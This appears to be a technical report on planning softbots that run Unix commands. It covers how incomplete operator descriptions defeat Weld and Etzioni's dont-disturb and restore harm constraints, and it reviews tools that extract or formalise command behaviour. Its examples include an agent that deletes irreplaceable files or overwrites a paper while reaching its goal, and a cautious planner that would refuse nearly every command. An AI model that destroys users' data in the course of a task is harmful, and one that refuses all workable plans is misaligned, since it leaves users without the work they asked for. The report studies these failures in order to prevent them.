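Every Unix command returns a number, its exit status, when it ends. By convention, zero means success and any other number means something went wrong. The pseudocode for Rodney distinguishes three results for each step: the command failed, the command ran but did not support the goal, or the step succeeded. After a success, Rodney updated its model with the operator's effects. Etzioni and colleagues do not explain how Rodney recognized a failure, but a softbot that relies on the exit status can mistake a failure for a success or a success for a failure.

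| | The intended effect happened | It did not happen, or only in part |
|---|---|---|
| **Exit status zero** | the ordinary case | rm got "no" for an answer; rm -f received a misspelled name; mv found that both names belonged to one file |
| **Any other status** | compress refused a file that was already compressed | rm deleted nine files and missed the tenth; mv lost the old target and then failed to copy |

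The Linux manual page *rm(1p)*, which reproduces the POSIX standard, gives the rules behind several of these entries. If the user has no write permission on a file, and rm is reading its input from a terminal, rm asks for confirmation and waits for a line of text. An answer other than yes leaves the file in place, and the exit status is still zero. A softbot that controls its shell through a terminal connection could run into this as follows:

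1. The softbot sends `rm notes.tex`. The file is write-protected, so rm asks its question and waits.
2. The softbot expects to be talking to the shell, and sends its next command, `ls -a`.
3. The rm program reads `ls -a` as the answer to its question. That is not a yes, so it leaves the file alone and exits with status zero.
4. The softbot records notes.tex as deleted and waits for a listing that never comes, because the shell never received the command.

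The question rm asks before deleting a protected file may not look like an error either. In the version that Oracle's *remove directory entries* describes, it consists of the file's permissions, as an octal number, and a question mark. If the softbot's connection does not count as a terminal, rm deletes the protected file without asking. Golden and colleagues describe their softbot as sending strings to the shell and receiving strings back, which is possible with or without a terminal. XII's ls operator has a precondition about which shell is running, but none of the published operators specifies the kind of connection.

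With the option -f, rm does not prompt for confirmation. It also does not report a missing file or change its exit status for one, so a misspelled name looks like a successful deletion. According to *rm(1p)*, historical versions of -f generally left the exit status unchanged even for files that they could not delete. The current standard forbids that, but a softbot in the early 1990s may well have used such a version.

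Partial failure is harder to represent. When rm receives several names and cannot delete one of the files, it writes an error message and goes on to the next. With ten names there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations of deleted and surviving files, and a nonzero status rules out only the one in which every file was deleted. The softbot's model will be wrong about the deleted files if it assumes the command changed nothing, and wrong about the surviving files if it assumes the command succeeded. It could parse the error messages, or delete the files one at a time and check each status, which gives up the convenience of using one command for many files.

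A failed command can also do more damage than a successful one. The OpenBSD manual describes a move between file systems as equivalent to three commands that delete the target, copy the source to its place, and delete the source, each running only if the one before it succeeded. If the disk fills up during the copy, mv reports an error and the source is safe, but the old target is already gone. Rodney's report describes updating the model only after a successful step. A softbot that assumed a failed mv had changed nothing would still list the old target as present.

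Some nonzero exit statuses do not indicate failure. The search command grep returns 1 when no line matches, and the softbot may have run it to check for that.

Even so, a planner that checks for failure has an advantage over a program that does not. Greenberg's *Understanding the POSIX Shell as a Programming Language* describes a script in the Steam gaming platform that deleted all of a user's files when the file system had an unexpected layout. The script used cd to find its own directory. When cd failed, the directory name was left empty, so the command to delete everything inside that directory applied to everything below the root. Rodney would have stopped at the failed cd and looked for another way to reach the goal.

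### Blaming the wrong step

When a step failed, Rodney only backtracked, but Etzioni and colleagues expected that the softbot would one day "aggressively investigate" whether the operator or the model was at fault.

Some operator defects are easier to find than others. If an operator lacks a precondition, its own command fails, whereas if it lacks an effect, its command works but a different command may fail later. Suppose a softbot renames /papers to /old using an mv operator that does not list the files' new paths, then runs wc on /papers/a.tex. The wc command fails even though its operator is correct.

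Rodney backtracked chronologically, returning to the most recent choice with untried options. Here that might be the choice of which file to count. Rodney would try /papers/b.tex, then /papers/c.tex, and so on through every stored path, and each attempt would fail for the same reason. The mv came before all these choices, so it would be among the last things Rodney revisited.

### Why backtracking cannot undo rm

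Rodney's pseudocode adds each executed step to the record used for backtracking, so the planner can track what it has done. However, returning to an earlier choice does not undo any changes those steps made to the disk.

Let $R(s)$ be the set of states that the softbot can reach from state $s$ with its commands. A goal is solvable from $s$ if it holds in some state in $R(s)$. If a command takes the softbot from $s$ to $s'$, then everything it can reach from $s'$ it could also reach from $s$:

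$$R(s') \subseteq R(s)$$

Suppose a command takes the system from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $R(s)$ is the set of states reachable from $s$. If some sequence of commands leads from $s'$ back to $s$, then $R(s') = R(s)$, and a wrong guess has only wasted time. After an `rm` on the only copy of a file, $R(s')$ contains no state in which the file exists, so a goal that needs the file can no longer be reached, even if it could be before.

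This is why Golden and colleagues found the usual definition of completeness unworkable for XII. In future work, they hoped to find one that suited domains with irreversible actions.

Weld and Etzioni expect the problem to arise less often, arguing that most actions are reversible. Their example is compress, which uncompress reverses. A softbot searching through old mail can uncompress the files, read them, and compress them again. They add that people have stabilized many environments, for instance by building reversible commands. Much of Unix fits this description. A second cd undoes the first, and a second chmod restores the old permissions if the softbot has a record of them.

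But a planner can judge whether a command is reversible only from the operators, so an unlisted effect can make an irreversible command look reversible. In the file-moving example, the softbot can move report from drafts to archive and back again. Every fact the operator lists returns to its original value, so in the model the two moves have no lasting effect. If archive held an older report, however, the first move destroyed it and the second did not bring it back.

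A planner could instead plan for every outcome before running anything. Golden and colleagues consider such contingent planning appropriate for "critical domains with irreversible actions", but call the growth in planning time daunting. With 20 independent yes-or-no unknowns, a full plan could need $2^{20}$ branches, or about a million. Those branches would still cover only the outcomes listed in the operators. If the mv operator leaves out the older report, no branch deals with losing it.

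## How does an incomplete operator mislead a planner that checks for harm?

A softbot that cannot undo an rm has to recognize a harmful command before running it. Weld and Etzioni developed a check for this, starting from science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which puts protecting people above obeying their orders. They describe two machines that do harm while achieving the goals people gave them. A softbot ordered to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files (documents written for a typesetting program) that nobody had backed up to tape. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, chunks of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway.

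Weld and Etzioni rejected several established ways of representing harm as needing too much computation or being too inflexible. A utility function ranks every state of the world by desirability, so the agent must look for the best plan instead of any plan that works, and in the worst case it has to examine every plan. An agent could use a general logic of time to prove each action harmless before taking it, but the computation is intractable. Engineers could tune a simple reactive agent so that it never does damage, but they would have to repeat the work for every kind of goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni chose a less expressive language, in which the user states what the agent must leave alone, because an ordinary planner can check such statements while it builds a plan.

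### Constraints that protect what is already true

The stronger of their two constraints, dont-disturb, names a condition that no step of a plan may make false. It overrides the user's orders, so a softbot that can free disk space only by destroying valuable files should refuse. Their example is

$$\text{dont-disturb}(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file}))$$

The constraint requires that, for every file f, either the file itself or (∨) a copy on tape remains. The hands-off constraint suggested for Rodney banned all deletion, but this one lets the softbot delete a file that it has backed up.

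Let $W_0$ be a logical description of the world at the start, $W_j$ the description after the plan's $j$-th action, and $\theta$ any way of filling in the variables. A sequence of $n$ actions satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every $\theta$,

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C\theta$$

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". If the planner has left the order of some steps open, every possible order has to pass.

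The definition protects only what was true at the start. Suppose the constraint is that nobody else may read Gore's files, and one of them, .plan, is already readable when the user gives the command. The agent must not expose any more of Gore's files, but it need not make .plan private. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study a stricter rule, under which a given formula must be false throughout the plan. Under that rule, one file that was already readable would rule out every plan.

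Weld and Etzioni chose the weaker rule partly to keep a user's constraints from contradicting each other. No general procedure can decide whether a set of absolute rules is consistent, but any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. They read their example, dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), as a ban on changing whether any object has property P. Under the printed definition it bans nothing, because no state makes P(x) ∧ ¬P(x) true. A user who wants the ban can write dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)) separately.

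Some changes are acceptable if the agent reverses them. The weaker constraint, restore, applies only to the final state $W_n$, and it gives way to the user's goal $G$:

$$W_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; \big(W_n \models C\theta \;\text{ or }\; G \models \neg C\theta\big)$$

With restore(compressed(f)), the softbot may uncompress files to read them but must compress them again before it finishes. A dont-disturb constraint takes priority over the user's goal, which takes priority over a restore constraint.

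### Testing a step before adding it

The planner applies the dont-disturb test before it adds a step to a plan. It compares each of the step's effects, E, with each constraint, C, and computes violation(E, C), the condition under which the effect would make the constraint false. If the effect is "not P" and the constraint is "P or Q", the result is "not Q", because making P false violates the constraint only when Q is also false. The result is True if the effect always violates the constraint and False if it never can.

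If the result is anything but False, the planner must use one of four repairs. The last column of the table applies them to Weld and Etzioni's case, in which the softbot has to free disk space under the tape constraint and considers running `rm paper.tex`.

| Repair | When the planner can use it | What the planner does | rm paper.tex |
|---|---|---|---|
| disavow | the effect's result was already true at the start | adds the step unchanged | not available, because paper.tex exists at the start |
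| confront | the effect has a secondary precondition | adds the goal of making that condition false before the step | not available, because the operator lists the deletion as unconditional |
| evade | the planner can keep the violation condition from being true after the step | adds whatever goals that requires | available, by copying paper.tex to tape |
| refuse | always | drops the step and looks for another | available |

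The case runs as follows:

1. The planner picks rm paper.tex because the operator lists an effect on disk use.
2. The operator also lists "paper.tex is not a file". Compared with the constraint, this effect gives the result "paper.tex is not written to tape".
3. To evade the harm, the planner needs a tape copy to exist after the rm. Since rm does not affect tapes, the copy has to exist before the rm too.
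4. The planner adds a backup step and places it before the rm.

If the machine has no tape drive, the planner rejects the step and tries another file or another way of freeing space. The test also catches a later step that would erase the tape. Applying the test to that step's effect gives the result "paper.tex is not a file", which is true by then, so the planner cannot allow the erasure unless it restores the file first.

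Disavowal matters for files the softbot makes for itself. A temporary file did not exist when the user gave the command, so the softbot can delete it at the end without a backup.

The test is fast. Each call takes time proportional to $e \times c$, where $e$ is the number of facts in the step's effects and $c$ is the size of the constraint. Checking an operator with six effects against a constraint with two parts takes about a dozen comparisons, and checking it against 50 such constraints takes about 600. Disavowal adds time proportional to the size of the starting state, and evasion adds the time needed to work out what must hold before the step. If the planner has not yet decided which file a step will act on, the test can be too strict, so the planner may miss a safe plan, but it will not accept an unsafe one.

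Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how refusals affect the search as a whole. Refusals leave fewer options at each point, which can speed up planning, but they can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan or keep it from ever stopping.

For restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the user's goal without considering tidiness. It then runs the same violation test on the effects of each step and adds a cleanup goal for each condition that was true at the start and that some step makes false. The cleanup steps need testing too, since wiping a countertop can drop crumbs on a clean floor. If the planner runs out of ways to reach a cleanup goal, it abandons that goal and tries the next.

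This procedure does not always produce the tidiest plan. If either of two commands would achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one that leaves a mess nobody can clean up, it will not go back and choose the other. Weld and Etzioni say this problem did not arise in the cases they investigated. They conjecture that a planner can usually handle cleanup goals one at a time, in any order, without undoing earlier ones, in which case the extra work grows only in proportion to the plan's length.

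### An overwritten paper

The next three cases were invented for this report. Each applies the 1994 test to an operator that leaves out one real effect.

Suppose /papers holds a file named paper.tex that nobody has backed up, and /drafts holds a different file with the same name. The user asks the softbot to move the draft to /papers, with the tape constraint in force. The mv operator lists two effects, and the planner tests both.

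```
constraint:  written.to.tape(f) or isa(f, file)

effect of mv                          violation
the draft is not in /drafts           False
the draft is in /papers               False
```

The check wrongly passes the move. The constraint concerns tapes and the existence of files, and neither of mv's two listed effects involves them, so the planner never reaches the four repairs. Under the STRIPS assumption, the older paper.tex is still a file after the move, but on the disk mv has replaced it. The planner would have required a backup before an rm that destroyed the same file.

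An operator with the missing effect might include these lines:

```
(when (and (parent.dir ?other ?new)       ; ILLUSTRATION: another file is in ?new
           (filename ?other ?n)           ; and its name
           (filename ?file ?n)            ; is the same as the moved file's
           (neq ?other ?file))
  (cause (isa ?other file) F))            ; that other file is destroyed
```

The test would then return "the older paper.tex is not written to tape". The planner could evade the harm by backing up the older file. It could also confront the effect, for example by renaming the older file so the names no longer clash. If it tried to delete the older file instead, the test would catch that rm too.

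A user might hope to avoid the problem by penalizing every change instead of naming particular ones. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, describes a planner that does this. It counts the facts whose truth values differ between the start and end of a plan, excluding changes the goal calls for, and looks for the plan with the lowest count. On ten of the twelve test problems it changed fewer facts than an ordinary planner, but planning took at least six seconds instead of about half a second.

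With the short mv operator, this method favors the destructive plan over one that renames the older file to paper.old before moving the draft.

| Plan | Unrequested changes, short mv operator | Unrequested changes, full mv operator |
|---|---|---|
| move the draft | 1: the draft leaves /drafts | 4: also the older file's existence, name and location |
| rename the older file, then move the draft | 3: also its old name and its new one | 3 |

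The count for the full operator depends on the writer listing all three facts about the destroyed file. With the incomplete operator, the planner counts the precaution as two extra changes and leaves it out.

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a representation rich enough to make the relevant distinctions, such as whether a vase is broken. They add that people usually design planning domains by hand for specific tasks, often without the symbols to represent many side effects. In the mv case, the planner has the symbol it needs, a fact for whether something is a file, but whoever wrote the operator did not connect mv with it.

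### A backup that has gone stale

In the overwriting case, the planner never detected any danger. A planner can also detect a danger and then rely on a false fact to remove it. Suppose the softbot handles three requests over five days under the same tape constraint.

| Date | Event | In the model, paper.tex is written to tape | The current text is on tape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | softbot copies paper.tex to tape | true | yes |
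| 3 June | softbot replaces one string with another throughout paper.tex | true | no |
| 5 June | user asks for more disk space, and the planner considers rm paper.tex | true | no |

The operator for replacing strings lists the change to the strings but not the effect on the backup. On 5 June the test correctly returns "paper.tex is not written to tape" as the condition for harm. The planner tries to evade the harm, which gives it the goal of having a tape copy. When it looks up that fact, the goal wrongly appears to be met already, so the planner adds no backup and the softbot deletes the only copy of the edited text.

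The fix is to give every operator that can change a file's text the effect "the file is not written to tape". This would not block editing, because under the constraint that effect is harmful only if the file no longer exists, and an edited file still exists. On 5 June the planner would find no valid tape copy and make one before the rm.

If a coauthor had made the changes on 3 June, no operator would have covered them, and the softbot would have had to compare the file's modification date with the tape's date.

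The mistake may be in the user's constraint rather than in the operators. If written.to.tape(f) means that some version of f is on a tape, the model is right on all three dates and the constraint is too weak. If it means that the current version is on a tape, the constraint is right and the operators are missing an effect. The planner does the same computation under either meaning, so it cannot detect which mistake someone has made.

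### A tidy directory with the wrong date

Suppose a user asks the softbot to find a message in old mail stored in compressed files. The user adds restore(compressed(f)). A colleague archives every directory that nobody has modified for a week, so the user also adds restore(modified.date(d, t)), meaning that each directory d should end with the date t it had at the start.

```
phase one   uncompress /mail/1993/letters.Z
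            grep "invoice" /mail/1993/letters

phase two   listed effect: letters is not compressed
              -> cleanup goal: letters is compressed
              -> new step:     compress /mail/1993/letters
            listed effects on directory dates: none
              -> no cleanup goal
```

The plan now passes the planner's checks for both constraints. But uncompress and compress both change the directory's entries, so each sets the modification date of /mail/1993 to the present. The compressed file is back, but the colleague's program will skip the directory for another week. The check in phase two wrongly passes because the planner looks for effects on dates and neither operator lists any.

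Even a user who had thought of dates in advance would be no better off. If the operator had listed the missing effects, the planner would have created a cleanup goal for the date, which it could reach by running touch, a command that can set a timestamp. It would have had to run touch after compress, because compress would otherwise change the date again.

### What a passed check guarantees

Write $M_j$ for the planner's description of the world after $j$ steps. For every condition $C$ under a dont-disturb constraint, a plan that passes the test satisfies

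$$M_0 \models C\theta \;\Rightarrow\; M_j \models C\theta$$

The user wants the same statement to be true of the real disk. It will be if the description and the disk agree on every fact that $C$ mentions, at the start and after every step. In the overwriting case they agree until the mv, but in the backup case they disagree from the start because of an edit two days earlier.

For the agreement to hold, three things are enough:

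- the starting description is correct and complete;
- nobody but the softbot changes anything;
- each operator lists every change that its command makes to the facts in $C$, and to any facts on which those changes depend.

This requires less than a complete description of each operator. For the tape constraint, someone has to check every operator for its effects on tapes and on whether files exist, but can ignore access times. However, each constraint on a new kind of fact requires checking all the operators again. Rodney had more than forty, and a user who types a constraint on directory dates can't tell whether anyone has checked them for effects on those dates.

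An operator that lists too many effects only inconveniences the user. For example, if an rm operator has no exception for files with a second directory entry, the planner will require a backup or refuse to run the command. When an effect is missing, the planner gives no such warning. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar consider some gaps inevitable in any model of a complex real-world setting, whether people write it or a machine learns it.

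Weld and Etzioni meant their scheme to illustrate the technical issues and how researchers might solve them, not to be the right way to design agents or formalize Asimov's law. They closed with a list of open questions, including whether such constraints are the right representation of harm and how an agent could weigh one harm against another without heavy computation. The most important question, they wrote, was how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information. The list does not mention operators with missing effects, which they had dealt with earlier by requiring every operator to describe all its effects.

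The assumption of complete information already conflicted with the group's other work. XII, which Golden and colleagues presented in the same year, treats missing facts as unknown. Under that treatment, the dont-disturb definition can leave files unprotected. Suppose the softbot has never listed /papers when the user gives a command. It lists the directory while planning, finds old.tex, and considers deleting it. The starting description did not imply that old.tex was a file, so the "if" part of the definition fails and the constraint does not protect old.tex. A planner that made the closed-world assumption would reach the same result by disavowal, because it would treat "old.tex is not a file" as true at the start and the deletion would seem to change nothing.

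The constraints govern only the agent's own steps, but other people can also cause damage. Weld and Etzioni suggest adding an argument to specify whose actions a constraint covers, so that a softbot could also try to prevent or clean up after damage by others. They doubt this would work well. The softbot has no representation of what other users are trying to do, so it might tidy up files that someone is still working on. It might also neglect useful work and spend all its time checking whether anyone was about to do something dangerous. They expect users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

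### Marking doubtful effects as unknown

Another possible remedy is the outcome U, which the compress operator gives to a file's length. Someone who suspects that mv can destroy files, but is not sure which, could write

```
(forall ((file ?other) :in (parent.dir $ ?new))   ; ILLUSTRATION
  (cause (isa ?other file) U))                    ; any file in ?new may be gone
```

The 1994 test does not cover an effect that makes P unknown. Weld and Etzioni assumed that effects are completely predictable, so each one makes a fact true or false. A planner that skipped unknown effects would behave as if the operator did not list them. A cautious planner would treat "P becomes unknown" like "not P", so the test would again return "not Q" for the constraint "P or Q". The dont-disturb definition supports the cautious reading. After the step, the description no longer implies P, and if Q is false it no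 longer implies "P or Q" either, so the plan breaks the constraint.

When an operator's uncertain effect covers many files, a cautious planner has to do extra work or refuse the action. Suppose /papers holds 200 files, of which 150 are backed up on tape. To move one draft there, the planner has to back up the other 50 or refuse. Without a tape drive, it refuses every move into /papers. After a successful move, the model also no longer includes the fact that the 200 files exist, so the softbot has to list the directory again.

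The operator's writer can narrow the effect to files with the same name as the moved one. The planner could then check for such a file with a single ls. But a writer who can state that condition already understands what mv does, and could write F instead of U. U is more useful where the writer has thought of an effect whose outcome varies, such as whether the old target survives a failed mv between file systems.

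To protect against effects that nobody thought of, a planner would have to treat every fact that an operator doesn't mention as unknown after the command runs, which means giving up the STRIPS assumption. Under the tape constraint, a cautious planner would then refuse practically every command. Even the backup command would leave it unknown whether the other files and their tape copies still existed.

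Experiments by Garland and Lesh give some idea of how much useful work such a planner would refuse. The researchers generated random planning problems and hid some preconditions and effects from the planner, so a plan could look correct and still fail. For each plan, they counted the risks, meaning the places where an unlisted effect or precondition could make it fail.

| | Problems about the order of 7 actions | Problems about the choice of 10 actions |
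|---|---|---|
| Plans generated | 195,254 | 341,469 |
| Fewest risks in any plan | 42 | 55 |
| Average number of risks | 49.4 | 72.0 |
| Plans that reached the goal | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| Of the tenth with the fewest risks, plans that reached the goal | 87.6% | 85.4% |

Every plan had at least one risk, so a planner that refused all risky plans would have refused every plan, including the three-quarters that worked. Choosing from the tenth of plans with the fewest risks cut the failure rate in the ordering problems from 23.3% to 12.4%.

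Garland and Lesh used random operators rather than ones modeled on real commands, and they measured whether a plan reached its goal, not whether it did damage on the way. Unlisted effects also have more chances to harm a protected file than to undo an ordinary precondition, because a dont-disturb condition has to hold until the plan ends and a precondition only until its step runs. With five incompletely described steps in a plan and 200 protected files, there are 1,000 pairs of a step and a file that it might destroy.

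Ranking plans by risk also means the softbot always runs one of them. It can retry a search for a mail message that fails one time in eight, but it can't undo an mv that destroys a paper one time in eight. It would still have to list the target directory before running such a command, or refuse to run it.

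## Can a command's description be made complete, or its gaps be planned around?

A person can find out whether mv destroys an older file by putting two scrap files with the same name in different directories and moving one onto the other. Etzioni and colleagues planned to have Rodney learn operators from such experiments. Researchers outside the softbot group did build programs that correct an action's description from the results of running it. Garland and Lesh cite papers by Gil (1994), Wang (1995), and Oates and Cohen (1996).

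An experiment tests only one situation. If the scrap files have different names, both survive, and the experimenter may conclude that mv is harmless. A learner therefore needs a way to choose which situations to try, and a command with many options has many possible situations.

### Testing a command in thousands of small file systems

Lazarek, Jung and colleagues ran into this problem in a 2025 workshop paper, *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, while looking for a way to check shell scripts before anyone runs them. One of their examples is the Steam script that deleted users' files. A repaired version deletes only if the directory is not the root of the file system. A one-character typo, `=` for `!=`, makes the script delete only if the directory is the root. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that searches scripts for suspicious patterns, does not recognize that the first version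 is safe or that the second is certain to do harm. To tell them apart, a checker needs a description of each command so that it can work out what the command would do.

Lazarek and colleagues propose that a language model read the command's manual and write down which command lines are valid. Another program then runs many of those command lines and records what happens. For rm with the options -f and -r, the result is

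$$\{\,p \text{ exists}\,\}\;\;\text{rm -f -r } p\;\;\{\,p \text{ does not exist, exit status } 0\,\}$$

This is a Hoare triple, which puts what must be true before a program runs on the left and what is true afterward on the right. A planner could read it as an operator with one precondition and one effect.

Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, describe a working system that does this:

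1. A language model (GPT-4o) reads the manual and lists the command's options and arguments, with a type for each, such as path or integer. It does not describe what the command does.
2. Caruca generates command lines with up to four options and pairs each with several small file systems. A path may lead to nothing, to a file, to an empty directory, or to a directory with one entry.
3. It runs each combination in a sandbox, which keeps the changes away from the real disk. It records the command's requests to the operating system and compares the files before and after.
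4. It turns these records into preconditions and effects.

For rm, step 2 produces 8,749,056 combinations. The effects come from real runs, so a mistake by the language model can leave an option untested but can't add an invented effect to the description.

The researchers compared Caruca's output with handwritten specifications for 60 commands, and it was correct for 59. The exception was git, which needs a directory with particular contents that Caruca cannot create. In a separate test of step 1 on 120 commands, the language model's list was perfect for 116. It missed three options for sort, for example. The handwritten specifications also contained errors. One described grep as always handling each line separately, which is false when grep counts lines with the option -c.

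The figure of 59 out of 60 covers less than a softbot would need. The 93 handwritten specifications came from four tools, and 69 of them came from two that make scripts run faster. Those two tools need information such as whether a command can work on pieces of its input in parallel. For that purpose, Caruca counts a command as having side effects if it writes to a path that its arguments do not name. Under this definition cp has no side effects, even when it overwrites a file the user wanted to keep, because the user named that file. Caruca records changes to files separately, in its preconditions and effects. These matched all 18 handwritten specifications from Shseer, a tool for finding scripts that might delete the wrong files.

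Whether Caruca discovers a particular loss depends on the file systems it tries. These are the possible results of running `mv report archive`:

| What archive is before the run | What the run shows |
|---|---|
| nothing | report is now named archive |
| a file | report has replaced it |
| an empty directory | report is in the directory |
| a directory holding notes.tex | report is in the directory with notes.tex |
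| a directory holding another file named report | the new report has replaced the older one |

The last row is the loss from the file-moving example. A directory with one entry reveals this loss only if the entry has the same name as the moved file. Caruca's published model also leaves out symbolic links (files that redirect to another path) and environment variables. It sorts the differences between the files before and after a run into seven kinds, such as a created file or a removed directory. None of the seven is a changed date or permission, so a softbot that relied on these descriptions would still have trouble with files that nobody has modified for a week.

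A study of more than 49,000 shell scripts on GitHub guided the choice of what to try. About 65% of the command lines had no options, and 99.6% had two or fewer. Caruca had tried the equivalent of 97.78% of the 666,468 command lines collected, but had run only about 10% of them in exactly that form. The higher figure assumes that a command treats all files alike regardless of name and behaves the same way with two arguments as with five. Lamprou and colleagues invented a counterexample, an rm that writes an extra file whenever it receives five names. Caruca would miss the extra file. A real exception is xargs, which runs whatever command its arguments contain, so testing it with a few sample arguments shows little about what it will do with others.

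With at most two options per command line, Caruca finished 103 of the 120 commands within an hour and was projected to finish all but one of the others within a day. Someone could therefore rerun it on each new version of a command. For example, POSIX permits three outcomes when mv receives two names for one file, and a run would show what the local mv does. The results would still cover only the situations Caruca tried.

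### Defining what the system is allowed to do

A formal semantics, a mathematical definition of a system's behavior, covers every situation within its scope, including those no one has tried. In 2014 Philippa Gardner, Gian Ntzik and Adam Wright published a logic for proving facts about programs that use a core part of the POSIX file system. It applied only to one program running at a time, and it could not handle symbolic links or paths containing `..`, which refers to the parent directory. A year later Ntzik and Gardner removed the restriction on paths and used the new logic to find bugs in well-known versions of `rm -r`.

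*SibylFS* (2015), by Tom Ridge and colleagues, defines the behavior of system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to create, rename or remove files. Because real systems differ, the definition gives a set of permitted results for each call, with variants for POSIX, Linux, OS X and FreeBSD. The researchers ran more than 21,000 tests on about 40 combinations of operating system and file system, checked the results against the definition, and found many differences and some serious flaws.

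A planner could use such a definition to check for harm. Let $A(c, s)$ be the set of states that the definition permits after command $c$ runs in state $s$. The command respects a condition $C$ if

$$C \text{ holds in } s' \quad \text{for every } s' \in A(c, s)$$

The planner would then not have to guess which permitted behavior a machine has, though it would refuse some commands that are safe on that machine. SibylFS covers only system calls, however, so someone still has to work out which calls each command makes. A move between file systems involves a series of calls that depends on where mv fails.

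*Smoosh* (2020), by Michael Greenberg and Austin Blatt, defines the language of the POSIX shell itself, including how the shell expands wildcards and variables. The definition can also be run as a shell. Greenberg and Blatt compared it with seven other shells on three sets of tests, including the POSIX test suite, and found that it followed the standard most closely. Smoosh can determine that `rm *` becomes `rm -r aips.tex old xii.tex`, as in the earlier example, but it does not cover what `rm` then does with those arguments.

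The checker that Lazarek and colleagues propose would follow a script step by step according to the definition of the shell, and use extracted specifications for separate programs such as `rm`. At a `cd`, it would follow both what happens if the command succeeds and what happens if it fails. The Steam script wiped users' files when its `cd` failed, and the checker would print a warning about that case. It would also warn about a script that runs `rm -r` on a directory and then tries to read a file inside it.

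Their paper suggests a monitor that would watch scripts the checker cannot settle in advance and stop them before a dangerous action. Like the softbot's check for harm, it would need a definition of which actions are dangerous, and Lazarek and colleagues point out that the shell has no settled definition of a correct script. CoLiS, a research project on Debian's installation scripts, supplied one criterion, that running a script twice should have the same result as running it once.

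### Recording which parts of an operator someone has checked

Until complete descriptions exist, planners have to work with partial ones. Garland and Lesh let the writer of a description mark which effects someone has checked and ruled out. The STRIPS assumption hides the difference between those effects and ones nobody has checked. They borrowed the idea from LCW and applied it to operators. A writer can state that an action does not rely on a certain fact, does not make it true, or does not make it false. The writer can also use shorthand to state that all of an action's preconditions, or all of its effects, are listed.

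The planner then looks for the risks in a plan, which come in four kinds:

| Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|
| possible clobbering | a step might have an unlisted effect that undoes a fact needed later |
| open precondition | a step might have an unlisted precondition that is false when the step runs |
| false precondition | according to the operators, a listed precondition will be false |
| hypothesized effect | the plan works only if a step has an effect that nobody has listed |

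The last two matter only when the operators offer no plan that should work and the planner is considering a gamble.

Finding the risks takes a single pass backward through the plan, so the time grows in proportion to the plan's length. In the file-moving example the plan was unlock(archive) and then move(report, drafts, archive), and the pass goes like this:

1. The goal is that report is in archive. The move achieves it, so nothing that the plan needs has to survive the move. The move might have an unlisted precondition, which is one risk.
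2. The move needs three facts: report is in drafts, drafts is writable, and archive is writable. The unlock step supplies the last of these.
3. The other two were true at the start and have to survive the unlock step. An unlisted effect of that step could undo either one, which adds two risks.
4. The unlock step might also have an unlisted precondition, which brings the total to four.

If someone checks chmod and declares its preconditions and effects complete, three of the four risks disappear. Declaring the move's preconditions complete as well removes the fourth. Garland and Lesh prove that a plan with no risks will reach its goal if the starting state is completely described and the operators, though possibly incomplete, contain nothing false.

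This plan can still destroy the older file named report, because the proof covers only the facts that the plan needs, and the goal does not mention that file. The user would have to add "the older report still exists" to the goal. The backward pass would then report a possible clobbering, because nobody has ruled out an unlisted effect of the move on that fact. Combined with Weld and Etzioni's constraints, these statements would let a planner show a user which protected conditions nobody has checked against which commands. For the tape constraint, it could list every operator that lacks a statement about whether files exist.

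The most cautious way to use the method is to break ties, choosing a plan without risks over an otherwise equal plan that might fail. Garland and Lesh also consider preferring whichever plan has fewer risks, but note that this can go wrong. A second plan with all the same risks and more can succeed where the first fails, if an extra step in the second happens to repair the damage.

### Eight versions of mv

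Robertson's (2012) master's thesis at Utah State University, *Planning in Incomplete Domains*, has the writer of an operator list possible preconditions and effects alongside the definite ones. Each choice of which possible ones are real gives one version of the operator, so three possible effects give $2^3 = 8$ versions. Robertson's planner, DeFAULT, looks for a plan that works under as many versions as possible.

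The following case is invented. A user wants to move a draft named paper.tex into /papers, which already holds an older paper.tex. The older text must survive, and the modification dates of /papers and of the draft must end as they began. The writer of the mv operator is unsure about three effects:

- O: mv replaces a file of the same name in the target directory
- D: mv changes the target directory's modification date
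- M: mv changes the moved file's modification date

The planner compares four plans. Plan 1 only moves the draft. Plan 2 renames the older file, moves the draft, and then resets the directory's date. Plan 3 moves the draft and resets both dates. Plan 4 renames the older file, moves the draft, and resets both dates.

| Effects that are real | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
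| none | works | works | works | works |
| M | fails | fails | works | works |
| D | fails | works | works | works |
| D, M | fails | fails | works | works |
| O | fails | works | fails | works |
| O, M | fails | fails | fails | works |
| O, D | fails | works | fails | works |
| O, D, M | fails | fails | fails | works |
| **Versions survived** | **1** | **4** | **4** | **8** |

An optimistic planner, which assumes that no doubtful effect is real, would choose plan 1 because it is the shortest. A pessimistic planner, which assumes that they all are, would accept only plan 4, and Robertson expects that in most problems it would find few plans or none. In the thesis's example, a printer might jam after feeding one sheet, so a pessimistic planner would conclude that no plan can print a second, although the printer may work perfectly. DeFAULT plans as if the harmful effects will not happen, but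 records with each fact the cases in which it would be false.

Counting versions becomes impractical as doubtful effects accumulate. If each of Rodney's forty or so operators had three, there would be $2^{120}$ versions, or about $10^{36}$. DeFAULT can instead count the separate causes of failure, called diagnoses. Plan 1 has three (O, D and M), plans 2 and 3 have one each, and plan 4 has none, which ranks the plans in the same order as the full count. A failure that needs two doubtful effects together would count for less, because it occurs in only two of the eight versions, while a failure with a single cause occurs in four.

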